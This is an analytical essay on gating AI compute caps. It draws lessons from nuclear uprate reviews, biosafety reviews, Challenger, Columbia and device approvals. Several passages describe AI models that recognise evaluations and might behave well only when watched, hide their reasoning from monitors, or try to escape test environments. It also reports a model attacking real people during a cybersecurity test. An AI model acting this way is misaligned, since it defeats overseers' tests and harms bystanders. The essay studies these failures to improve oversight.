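Some of the ETOPS approach would still apply to a compute cap, above all the link between a longer allowance and a stricter standard. Suppose reviewers have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a step at each yearly gate. If governments moved to two gates a year, reviewers would have to cut that chance to about 5% per gate to keep the yearly risk the same. Faster steps without more reliable review would be more dangerous, even if every model so far had passed.

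### The costs of going slowly

Supporters of *Plan A*, which would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, have another argument for speed, which is that delay has its own dangers. Astral Codex Ten considers the collapse of the agreement the biggest of these. The main precedent it cites is the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before a suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026. By its account, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

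For example, if an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63% chance of lasting nine years and a 74% chance of lasting six. Shortening the interval between steps partway through, as in the example at the start of this section, would therefore give the parties a better chance of finishing, provided the faster pace didn't frighten one of them into leaving.

Hidden computing power is another concern. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that cheated could secretly train a dangerous military AI on the remaining 1.5%, and the group calculates that the government would need somewhat more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. By then, a cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP and doubled yearly would only just allow training runs on the scale of Grok 4 again.

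Better chips and algorithms would make the agreement harder to enforce. According to Astral Codex Ten, a model that needs a city-sized data center today might later need only a university lab's hardware, and inspectors could not search every lab. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP after nine years, not far above the threshold below which Scher and colleagues would let anyone train freely. Limits on algorithm research could slow this trend, but stopping it completely could take authoritarian measures or a broader economic slowdown, according to Astral Codex Ten.

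The last drawback of delaying AI is that other dangers continue in the meantime. More capable systems might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and at some point the added risk from such dangers would exceed the risk that further AI safety work would remove. Astral Codex Ten puts that point decades away, not centuries.

Most of these drawbacks build up over a decade or more, so they are better arguments against an indefinite halt than against yearly steps. They also give governments a reason to hurry that is unrelated to whether the next model is safe. A treaty close to collapse might justify taking a larger risk, but it would not be evidence that the risk had fallen. If governments enlarged the steps for that reason alone, that would be drift, even if they were right to do it.

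### Dry tinder

A collapse would also be more dangerous if the parties had built up a large stock of chips by then. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by the research organization Forethought, estimates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040. It gets these figures by counting tenfold increases in compute, each of which would make the explosion about five times faster. *Plan A* has two of these increases by 2033 (5² = 25) and four by 2040 (5⁴ = 625). An explosion that would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

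The true figures are probably lower, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available. But the calculation leaves out software. Under *Plan A*, companies would publish their new algorithms, including ones too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the agreement could use them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

Supporters of faster steps can use this to argue against waiting, since the stock of chips grows every year, but it is an equally strong argument against adding to the stock. By the same rule of thumb, if the total computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a collapse after five years would mean progress about 25 times faster than at the start. If governments held growth to 10% a year, a collapse after ten years would make progress only about twice as fast. The longer delay would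 be much less dangerous because there would be fewer chips to misuse.

Faster steps could even make the problem worse by giving companies a reason to build more data centers, unless the agreement also limited the total number of chips.

Forethought's critique therefore leans toward the opposite plan, in which governments stop building chips and let capability rise slowly through better software. It acknowledges that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to check than small ones that reason in a form people can't read, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. But governments could add chips later if software proved too risky, whereas a world that had started with chips would have to destroy valuable data centers and factories to change course. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of follow-up questions, also suggests exploring a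 version that relies mainly on compute limits, partly because they would be easier to enforce.

How much harm the extra chips do depends on what would happen without an agreement. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, using the chips to make it faster adds little harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent the explosion, the extra chips could cause the disaster.

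### Three questions of fact

People who expect drift and people who think speed can be earned would both welcome faster steps if safety methods improved faster than the models. Both would also expect companies to ask for faster steps. They disagree on three questions about what would happen in practice.

- **What does a pass record show?** A run of passes is a good reason to speed up only if unsafe models would usually have failed.
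- **Do standards slip?** The ETOPS limits were published numbers that mostly became stricter as the allowance grew, whereas a compute gate would depend more on reviewers' judgment.
- **Do governments raise the pace without new evidence?** The FAA granted the extra 27 minutes in the North Pacific at the industry's request and kept the old shutdown rate. Governments might treat a compute cap that way at every renegotiation.

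## What a long run of passed gates shows

A strict gate and a useless one can both produce a long run of passes. U.S. nuclear regulators have approved hundreds of requests and refused almost none, so their records are a good place to look for ways to tell the two apart.

### Nuclear reviews that nearly always end in approval

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a maximum power for each reactor, and an owner who wants to exceed it applies for a *power uprate*, much like a step under a compute cap. According to the NRC's *Power Uprates*, the agency uses the owner's data and accident analyses to confirm that the plant can run safely at the higher level.

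NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 172 approvals between 1977 and 2021, which together added about as much capacity as eight large reactors. It leaves out unsuccessful applications, so it can't be used to calculate a pass rate. Borchardt's *Status Report on Power Uprates* (2013) also covers applications that weren't approved, but only for a single year. By then the NRC had approved 148 uprates and was reviewing 14 more. One owner had withdrawn an application because it was retiring a damaged plant, and the report lists no refusals.

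The reviews still held some owners back. The NRC had suspended its review of seven of the 14 applications. Four reactors had an unresolved problem with protection against a burst steam or water pipe, and the other three lacked a new safety system that their applications relied on. Three more applications, for the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, dated from 2004. All 14 reactors eventually got their increases, but Browns Ferry waited 13 years. A count of refusals would not include this delay, but under a compute cap with yearly gates, the same wait would appear as 13 failures in a row.

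The NRC also had to reverse one approval after a supplier reported a problem that the NRC's review had missed. In January 2004 it let the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska raise its power by 1.6%, based on the use of a more precise flow meter. The supplier, Westinghouse, then told the plant's owner that the meter might be inaccurate, and in May the NRC restored the old limit before the owner had used the new one.

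License renewals have a similar record. A reactor's first license lasts up to 40 years, and its owner can apply for 20 more. The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists 98 reactors with renewed licenses by January 2026 and no refusals. Owners withdrew applications for three reactors, two of which later returned to the queue.

Critics have called this a formality. According to the Associated Press's *Finger pushing* (2011), the process resembled "an elaborate rubber stamp". Reporters found that NRC paperwork sometimes matched the owner's application word for word, and that the agency relied much more on documents than on inspections. In 2007, the NRC's inspector general had found that staff did not consistently verify what owners told them about their plants' operating history.

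The agency tightened its procedures, and by 2010 the inspector general was satisfied. *Nuclear Reactor License Renewal* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), then examined parts of eight reviews and found that staff had generally followed the rules. But GAO did not assess the quality of the reviews. Auditors can confirm that reviewers completed every step without learning whether those steps would catch an unsafe reactor.

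### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

One of these approvals led to damage within months. The Quad Cities plant in Illinois has two reactors that boil water to drive turbines. In each, a large metal steam dryer removes droplets from the steam before it leaves the reactor vessel. In December 2001 the NRC let both reactors raise their power by 17.8%, and Unit 2 began running at the higher level in March 2002. By June its steam was carrying too much water. Operators shut the reactor down in July and found that a plate had broken off the dryer. They repaired the dryer, but it cracked again in 2003, and later that year Unit 1's dryer also lost a piece.

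Borchardt explains that steam flows faster after an uprate and can start to resonate as it passes the openings of side pipes, much like air blown across the top of a bottle. The pressure waves strike the dryer repeatedly until the metal cracks from fatigue. Loose pieces can then affect safety equipment downstream. The effect varies greatly from plant to plant because it depends on pipe layout and dryer shape.

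The NRC had plenty of experience with uprates by then, but nearly all of it was with small ones. Its list shows 70 approvals before the day it approved Quad Cities. Only one was for more than 8%, and the agency had granted it six weeks earlier. (The list omits six older increases of 10% to 24% at plants with provisional licenses.) Dozens of reactors had run well with 5% more power, but that was weak evidence about a problem that appears when steam moves much faster.

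After the damage, the reviewers required owners of similar reactors to supply detailed analyses of their steam dryers. Doubts about one of these analyses delayed a power increase at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi by seven months. The plant's owner put instruments on the dryer to check the predictions as it raised the power. The gate became stricter because the first failure was visible and not catastrophic, but an AI developer might get no such warning.

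### A gate that few projects reached

A high refusal rate can also mislead. From 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed proposals to fund experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen more contagious or more deadly, under a process known as P3CO. *Research Reviews*, published by ASPR, the HHS office that ran the process, lists all four projects reviewed. In 2018 the reviewers accepted two influenza projects with changes. They judged the risky parts of two others, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed.

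Half of all projects were refused, which sounds strict, but the record is so short that one disputed case matters. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the 2019 project as acceptable with extra safeguards, which conflicts with ASPR's account. In both accounts, the government funded the project only without the risky experiments.

The larger problem was that few projects reached HHS. Funding agencies decided which proposals to refer, and the rule covered research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. GAO found no standard for applying that phrase, so HHS could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should. One critic alleged in NIH's *Written Public Comments* (2022) that the agencies never forwarded most eligible projects. An earlier funding pause, in 2014, had covered 21 projects, although it applied to a broader class of research.

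A later GAO review found that HHS reports the number of higher-risk projects to other federal officials but not more widely, so outsiders can't settle the question by counting. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and sends borderline cases to an independent body. A compute gate would need an equally clear rule about which training runs must pass it, or developers could keep a clean record by not submitting their most worrying models.

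### Weak cases that never reach a verdict

High pass rates also have an innocent explanation, which is that applicants learn early whether they are likely to succeed. The NRC asks owners to tell it about planned uprates in advance, and its staff meet with them before they apply. During a review, the staff ask for missing information and give the owner time to supply it. A company with a hopeless case can drop out and save its money.

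Licenses for new reactors show how much this can hide. The NRC accepted 18 applications for large new reactors for review from 2007, then suspended or canceled ten of the reviews at the applicants' request. The other eight all led to licenses. The pass rate was therefore 100% of decisions but only 44% of applications. (In 2022 the NRC did refuse an application for a much smaller reactor from the startup Oklo, which had not supplied enough information.)

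| Review | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or halted by applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power uprates, 1977–2021 | 172 | None listed | At least 1 |
| First license renewals, 2000–January 2026 (reactors) | 98 | 0 | 3 |
| Large new reactors, from 2007 (applications) | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| P3CO, 2018–2024 (projects) | 2 | 2 | None listed |

Withdrawals are only weak evidence that a gate is strict, because many have nothing to do with safety. Borchardt reports that owners had recently canceled ten planned uprates for commercial reasons. One of these projects had already had an early public meeting with the NRC.

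Drug development offers better evidence, because candidates fail in trials that measure whether they work. In a study covering 2011 to 2020, the trade group BIO found that only about 29% of drugs in phase II trials, the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients, advanced to phase III. About 58% of drugs in phase III, where trials are larger, advanced to an application for approval. Not all the others failed their trials, because companies abandoned some for business reasons.

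The US Food and Drug Administration then approved about 91% of the applications. That pass rate is believable because so many candidates had already failed. Of every 100 drugs that entered phase II, only about 15 reached the market. The approval rate alone would make the FDA look nearly as lenient as the NRC.

AI developers could likewise test their models first and submit only the good ones. However, reinforcing a steam dryer to satisfy reviewers makes the dryer stronger, while retraining a model until it passes may only teach it to pass. Repeated attempts would weaken the gate even if nobody tried to cheat. If a gate passes 10% of unsafe models and a developer privately tries ten versions of an unsafe one, the chance that at least one version passes is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the results are independent.

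Reviewers who saw only the version that passed would think their gate was strict. To interpret a pass, they would need to know how many versions the developer had tried. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with unpublished trials, which is one reason companies have to register most trials publicly.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

Suppose a scheme has held eight gates and every model has passed. If each model had the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of eight passes in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 31%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, eight passes can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in three. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 passes in a row, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299, which is longer than any government could wait at one gate a year.

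Even 299 passes would only show that models rarely fail the test. To learn whether they are safe, reviewers also need to know how often unsafe models pass. Take someone who thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe, and a gate that passes 95% of safe models but also 70% of unsafe ones. After one pass, the probability that the model is safe is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%

After five independent passes by the same model, it is

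0.95⁵ ÷ (0.95⁵ + 0.70⁵) = 82%

If the gate passed only 10% of unsafe models, a single pass would raise the probability to 90% (0.95 ÷ 1.05), which is higher than five passes at the weaker gate would raise it.

The starting point matters as well. After five passes at the weaker gate, someone who began at 90% would be at 98%, but someone who began at 10% would be at only 34%. Two governments with the same record could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to enlarge the next step.

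A failure is much more informative than a pass, even at the weaker gate. That gate fails 5% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so a single failure after five passes would cut the probability of safety from 82% to 43%. Reviewers who explained away one failure because of a good record would be discarding their most useful evidence.

Nobody knows the real percentages for an AI gate. Reviewers could estimate how often unsafe models pass by planting deliberately unsafe ones, but those might be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous by accident. Real test results can also be ambiguous, as Anthropic has found under its own safety policy, and both percentages would depend on how reviewers treat those cases.

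### Shared blind spots

The 82% figure assumes the five passes are independent, so each review has a fresh chance of catching a flaw that earlier ones missed. If every review uses the same tests, an unsafe model that gets through once will probably get through every time. In the extreme case where every review of a model gives the same result, the second to fifth passes add no evidence.

| Unsafe models that pass | Reviews | Chance of safety after 1 pass | After 5 passes |
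|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independent | 58% | 82% |
| 70% | Same blind spot | 58% | 58% |
| 10% | Independent | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | Same blind spot | 90% | 90% |

The NRC's license renewal review mainly covers how the owner will manage the aging of parts such as pipes and cables. By design, it excludes earthquakes, security and emergency planning, which the agency handles through its other oversight. Doubling the 98 renewals would therefore still give no evidence that the reactors would withstand an earthquake.

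A flaw in material that several decisions rely on can also undermine them all at once. The NRC renewed the Peach Bottom and Turkey Point plants' licenses a second time, then moved their end dates back to those set by the first renewal. According to Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*, the agency's chairman described this as a legal decision about the wording of an environmental statement that the agency uses for all renewals. Both approvals had relied on that statement, and nobody had found a technical fault in either plant.

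Reviewers can save effort by reusing earlier work. NRC's *License Renewal Progress* describes a program, begun in 2024, that draws on previous reviews to help finish each renewal in 18 months. The effort saved might go to harder questions, but any mistake in the earlier reviews is more likely to go uncorrected.

A second group of reviewers helps only if it examines the evidence itself. Uprates at the St. Lucie plant in Florida were delayed by several months in 2012 because NRC staff and an independent advisory committee had concerns about how well nuclear fuel conducts heat. The owner's new analysis found only a modest effect. The NRC now expects that the committee won't need to review most uprates, according to *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* by NEI, the industry's trade group. NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* forecasts 32 more applications from 2026 to 2032,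 so the change could remove an independent check from many decisions.

### Why a larger model is a new case

The calculations so far concern one model that passes several times. In a stepwise scheme, each gate would usually test a different, larger model. Five passes by five models give some evidence of how careful the developers are and how well their methods have worked, but the sixth model could have abilities that none of the others had. A model that can't plan an escape from its developers' control will pass a test for attempted escapes whatever its goals are.

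The next step can be riskier than the first was, even after a clean record. Suppose there is a 50% chance that models become dangerous within nine doublings of compute, and that if they do, each doubling is equally likely to be the one where it happens. The risk at the first doubling is then 5.6%. If the first eight are safe, the chance that models become dangerous within the nine drops from 50% to 10%. But all of that 10% now falls on the ninth doubling, so it is almost twice as risky as the first.

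The result depends on the assumption that any danger lies within those nine doublings. If the danger were equally likely to lie far beyond them, the ninth step would be only slightly riskier than the first. If safety methods improved between steps, the ninth might be safer than the first. Still, the safety of earlier steps does not show that the next one is safe. The uprate at Quad Cities was more than twice as large as all but one of the earlier approvals on the NRC's list, and nothing in dozens of smaller increases had indicated that the damage would occur.

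Passed gates are evidence about larger models when reviewers understand why the earlier models were safe. If researchers could show that a training method reliably gives a model the intended goals, and that this doesn't depend on the model's size, success with small models would be good evidence about large ones. Such an explanation would justify a faster schedule much better than the number of passes could.

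### Models that suspect a test

AI tests can miss problems because the model, unlike a steam dryer or a drug, may realize that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

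If a model suspects that it is being tested, reviewers can no longer assume that they are seeing how it would act in ordinary use. The suspicion may not have changed its behavior, and considering a possibility is different from believing it. But an unsafe model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will produce results like those of a safe one, and repeating the test won't distinguish them.

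The remaining 4% of cases would help only if reviewers ran a great many cases in total. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it isn't suspicious, and never when it is. If it were never suspicious, reviewers would need 299 cases for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it were suspicious in 96% of cases, they would need about 7,500, or 25 times as many.

Even that may be too optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and some of the 4% may be such cases. AISI also found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

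In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If that continued under a stepwise scheme, later passes would be weaker evidence of safety than earlier ones. For example, if the share of unsafe models passing the gate rose from 10% to 70% over several years, a pass for a model that reviewers initially thought 50% likely to be safe would mean a 90% chance of safety at first and only 58% by the end. Meanwhile, the pass record would keep improving because the gate would be stopping fewer models.

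Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behavior.

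Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such a failure as important evidence. A developer could argue that it doesn't count because the model thought nobody would get hurt, but the original incident involved real people.

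## How the standard for passing can slip

When reviewers explain away one bad result, the next becomes easier to explain away. If they raise the cap despite an anomaly and nothing terrible follows, they come to expect anomalies of that size and judge the next model against them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*. She developed the idea by studying nearly a decade of NASA decisions that ended with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

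### Burned seals on the shuttle's boosters

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were made of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The designers expected no hot gas to touch either ring. NASA's rules also required a backup for critical parts, and the second ring backed up the first.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, traced how far NASA moved from these requirements. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when it should have closed. By the end of 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster program, accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure in the motor had built up, and they reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. In March 1983, about a week before the next launch, a senior NASA official waived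 the rule requiring a dependable backup.

Meanwhile, inspectors were finding damage on boosters recovered after flights.

| Flight | What inspectors found | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a first ring | Did not raise it at the next flight review |
| February 1984 | Burns on first rings in two joints | Accepted burns of up to 0.090 inches |
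| January 1985 | Soot had passed a first ring, and heat had reached a second | Accepted it because exposure was short and there was a second ring |
| April 1985 | A first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had burned too | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision replaced a standard of no damage with a numerical limit. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. The margin was only about 5%, but NASA concluded in its problem log that the burns were "not a constraint to future launches."

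The ring from April 1985 had lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one never had. His team blamed the leak test before launch, which had used too little air pressure to reveal a bad seal, so they raised the pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and the holes let more hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

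Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other joints too. Instead, five days before Challenger's launch, someone marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system. Mulloy called this an error. The Thiokol engineer who had asked for the closure said he did so "because I was asked to do it." His team was still looking for a solution when he made the request.

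### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected temperatures at the launch site to fall well below freezing. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to fill a gap. In the Commission's account of the launch decision, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

The rings were at that temperature on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, when soot got past a first ring. So even the engineers who opposed the launch had taken their limit from a flight with damaged seals.

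One NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the company's advice. Someone on the call noted that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had examined the rings from both flights, replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify the danger. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

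Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a motor was ready to fly. That night, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and his staff could not. A compute gate could change in the same way. The agreement might still require developers to show that a larger model would be safe, while in practice reviewers had to prove it dangerous before they could refuse.

The evidence on cold was stronger than anyone on the call realized. Managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Commission also included the undamaged flights. Rings in the joints between booster segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

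The air temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

### People who mostly followed the rules

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, since each safe return seemed to justify another risk. The 24 flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety. Even if every launch had carried a 10% chance of disaster, NASA would have had an 8% chance of completing all 24 safely (0.9²⁴).

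In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains why she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled. She began the research looking for a case of misconduct, but more than a year later she found that actions the Commission had treated as violations followed NASA's procedures. For example, commissioners had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but a waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle parts too, because NASA required engineers to judge the risks that remained after they had done all they could.

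Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers discovered damage, officially recorded it as a possible danger, studied it, and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. If it came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting damage the next time. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had prepared many of the earlier analyses that found the rings acceptable.

She gives three reasons why this went on for so long. Staff had come to share the belief that the joint was safe enough. Tight budgets and schedules made compromises between cost and safety seem normal. And the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was, because thick packets of engineering charts were cut to two pages and ten minutes for the top review. After the January 1985 flight, an 18-page analysis that discussed cold was reduced to a one-page chart that didn't mention it.

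If Vaughan is right, a compute gate could weaken even with honest reviewers who followed every procedure. An audit like the GAO's review of nuclear license renewals would not detect this weakening.

Some of the evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell higher-level managers about the launch constraint, and the Commission found that those managers apparently did not know of it. Vaughan also overstates one of the Commission's errors. She objects that the Commission said a 1977 memo called the joint's design unacceptable, when the memo called making "no change" to the design unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history describes the memo just as she does, and also quotes a 1979 memo by the same engineer that called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable".

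In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) finds Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but thinks she relies too much on people having followed the rules, since they could have used the rules as cover. He also notes that she had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records show. Contractors very rarely recommended against a launch, and Thiokol's engineers did so without firm data. Boisjoly had a different complaint, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

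The disagreement matters for anyone designing a gate. If engineers are privately alarmed, a safe way to report their concerns could stop a bad decision. It would help much less if they believed the risk was acceptable.

### Columbia's foam

Seventeen years later, NASA lost another shuttle after accepting a different fault. A large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia reentered the atmosphere on February 1, 2003, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

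The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight and that most missions had shed foam, in violation of the design requirements. NASA still did not fully understand why the foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. The day after the accident, the shuttle program's manager said of the earlier strikes, "We were comfortable with it" (Vaughan, *NASA Revisited*, 2006). Engineers had asked for satellite images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that repairs could wait until after landing.

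NASA had at least tested damaged O-rings before accepting them, but the evidence was often weaker with Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it. Managers also tolerated parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had succeeded, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*.

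The second accident suggests that a famous investigation isn't enough to stop standards from slipping again. But the Board's report on it is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she joined the Board's staff and wrote a chapter of the report. The theory also draws on cases that ended in disaster, as Rasmussen's model does. The two accidents show that a standard can slip inside a skilled organization, but they don't show how likely this is at a gate.

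The reviewers at a compute gate would also differ from those at a shuttle review. NASA was both Thiokol's customer and the shuttle's operator, so it wanted to launch. Reviewers at a gate would not be building the models, though their governments might badly want the next step.

### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

A standard can also slip over a long series of comparisons, even if no reviewer ever overlooks an anomaly. In the United States, most new medical devices that need a review reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, rather than prove directly that it is safe and effective, and usually doesn't need a clinical trial. The new device can then serve as the comparison for the next.

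DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for an artificial hip called the ASR XL, in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The company recalled it in 2010. In data from England and Wales, about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. In many cases, metal particles from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the comparisons behind the ASR XL through a family tree of 95 devices reaching back more than five decades. Some of the oldest were metal-on-metal hips that were sold before the 1976 law created the route and that surgeons had long since stopped using. A device's failure in patients did not automatically remove it from the family tree, so a new hip could owe its legal standing to these abandoned designs.

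In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the whole route. Regulators had never systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices for safety and effectiveness, so being equivalent to one of them proved little. The institute concluded that the FDA could not make the route a real test of safety while it relied on such comparisons. It did not claim that the devices already on the market were unsafe.

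Defenders of 510(k) argue that it brings useful improvements to patients quickly and that most changes are too small to justify a new trial. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calculated that more than 99.5% of the applications he studied had not led to the most serious kind of recall between 2005 and 2009. This is good evidence that the route usually works for ordinary devices, but weaker evidence about slow failures, since a recall happens only after someone notices the harm. National registries that counted repeat operations revealed the problem with the hip.

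The FDA tightened the standard in 2016, when it required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to submit direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. By then tens of thousands of people had received the recalled hips.

A gate would work like the 510(k) route if a developer could pass by showing that a new model behaved much like the last approved one. This might be reasonable for two models trained with nearly the same compute. But after nine doublings of compute, reviewers would be relying on a chain of comparisons that began with a model trained on about one five-hundredth as much.

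### A limit that rises 10% at a time

A simple calculation shows how far a limit could move without anyone proposing a large change. Suppose the original standard allows 10 anomalies per 1,000 tests. Each new model shows 20% more than the current limit. The reviewers compromise by moving the limit up by half the excess, and the developer fixes enough of the remaining problems to meet it. If *L* is the old limit, the new one is

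*L* + ½ × (1.2*L* − *L*) = 1.1*L*

| Gate | Limit before | New model's first result | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| 8 | 19.5 | 23.4 | 21.4 |

Each decision raises the limit by only 10%, but after eight gates the limit has more than doubled, from 10 to 21.4 (1.1⁸ = 2.14). Reviewers at the first gate would probably have refused to raise it that far in one step. Reviewers at the eighth gate see a model that is 20% over the current limit, just as the first model was, although its result is 134% above the original limit.

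The slipping limit also speeds up the scheme. Suppose the cap can double at each yearly gate, but a developer held to the original standard would need an extra year each time to fix its model. Under that standard, the cap would double every two years and grow 16-fold in eight years. If the limit slips enough for the developer to pass every year, the cap grows 256-fold in the same period, even though nobody has changed the step size or the interval.

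The result depends on new models continuing to exceed the current limit. This could happen if larger models were harder to control, or if developers did only as much safety work as they expected reviewers to demand. If every model instead showed 12 anomalies, the limit would rise to 11, then 11.5, then 11.75, and never go above 12.

Chance alone could also push the limit up if reviewers raised it after bad results but never lowered it after good ones. Suppose four of eight models have results 20% above the current limit and four have results 20% below it. If reviewers moved the limit halfway toward each result, it would end up about 4% below where it started. If they did this only for results above the limit, it would end up 46% higher (1.1⁴ = 1.46).

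### How to tell slippage from learning

A rule that the limit can never rise would avoid this problem, but the first limit may be too strict. Some increases would then be justified, but they would look the same as slippage in a table of past limits.

Reviewers who relax a limit have learned something if they can name new evidence that the old limit was stricter than safety required. The standard has slipped if their only reason is that models keep exceeding the limit and nothing bad has happened.

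Challenger shows that new evidence isn't enough unless it addresses the danger that the old limit guarded against. NASA had required that no gas reach the rings because a leak could destroy the shuttle. When it accepted burned rings, it cited a laboratory test showing that a ring with a cut of known depth could still seal. The test did not show that burns in flight would stop at that depth, or that the first ring would always seal, so NASA had not shown that the old standard was too strict.

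Reviewers should also say in advance what result would make them return to the old limit. NASA accepted the rings based on a prediction that no burn would exceed 0.090 inches. A burn of 0.171 inches disproved that prediction and removed the basis for the looser standard, but Mulloy's team found a separate explanation for that ring and kept flying. By contrast, aviation regulators cut the ETOPS allowance for some Boeing 787s once their engines proved unreliable.

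Suppose a gate fails any model that tries to break out of its test environment in more than 1% of trials, and a new model does so in 1.2%. The reviewers find that a confusing instruction caused half of these attempts. They correct it and rerun the test, and the rate falls to 0.6%. Passing the model would be reasonable, because the reviewers fixed a flaw in the test.

Reviewers should then run the corrected test on earlier models too. If the same instruction inflated those models' results when reviewers chose the 1% limit, the right limit for the corrected test might be 0.5%, and the new model would still fail. Correcting the new model's score without revisiting the limit would make the gate easier to pass, even if the evidence for the correction was sound.

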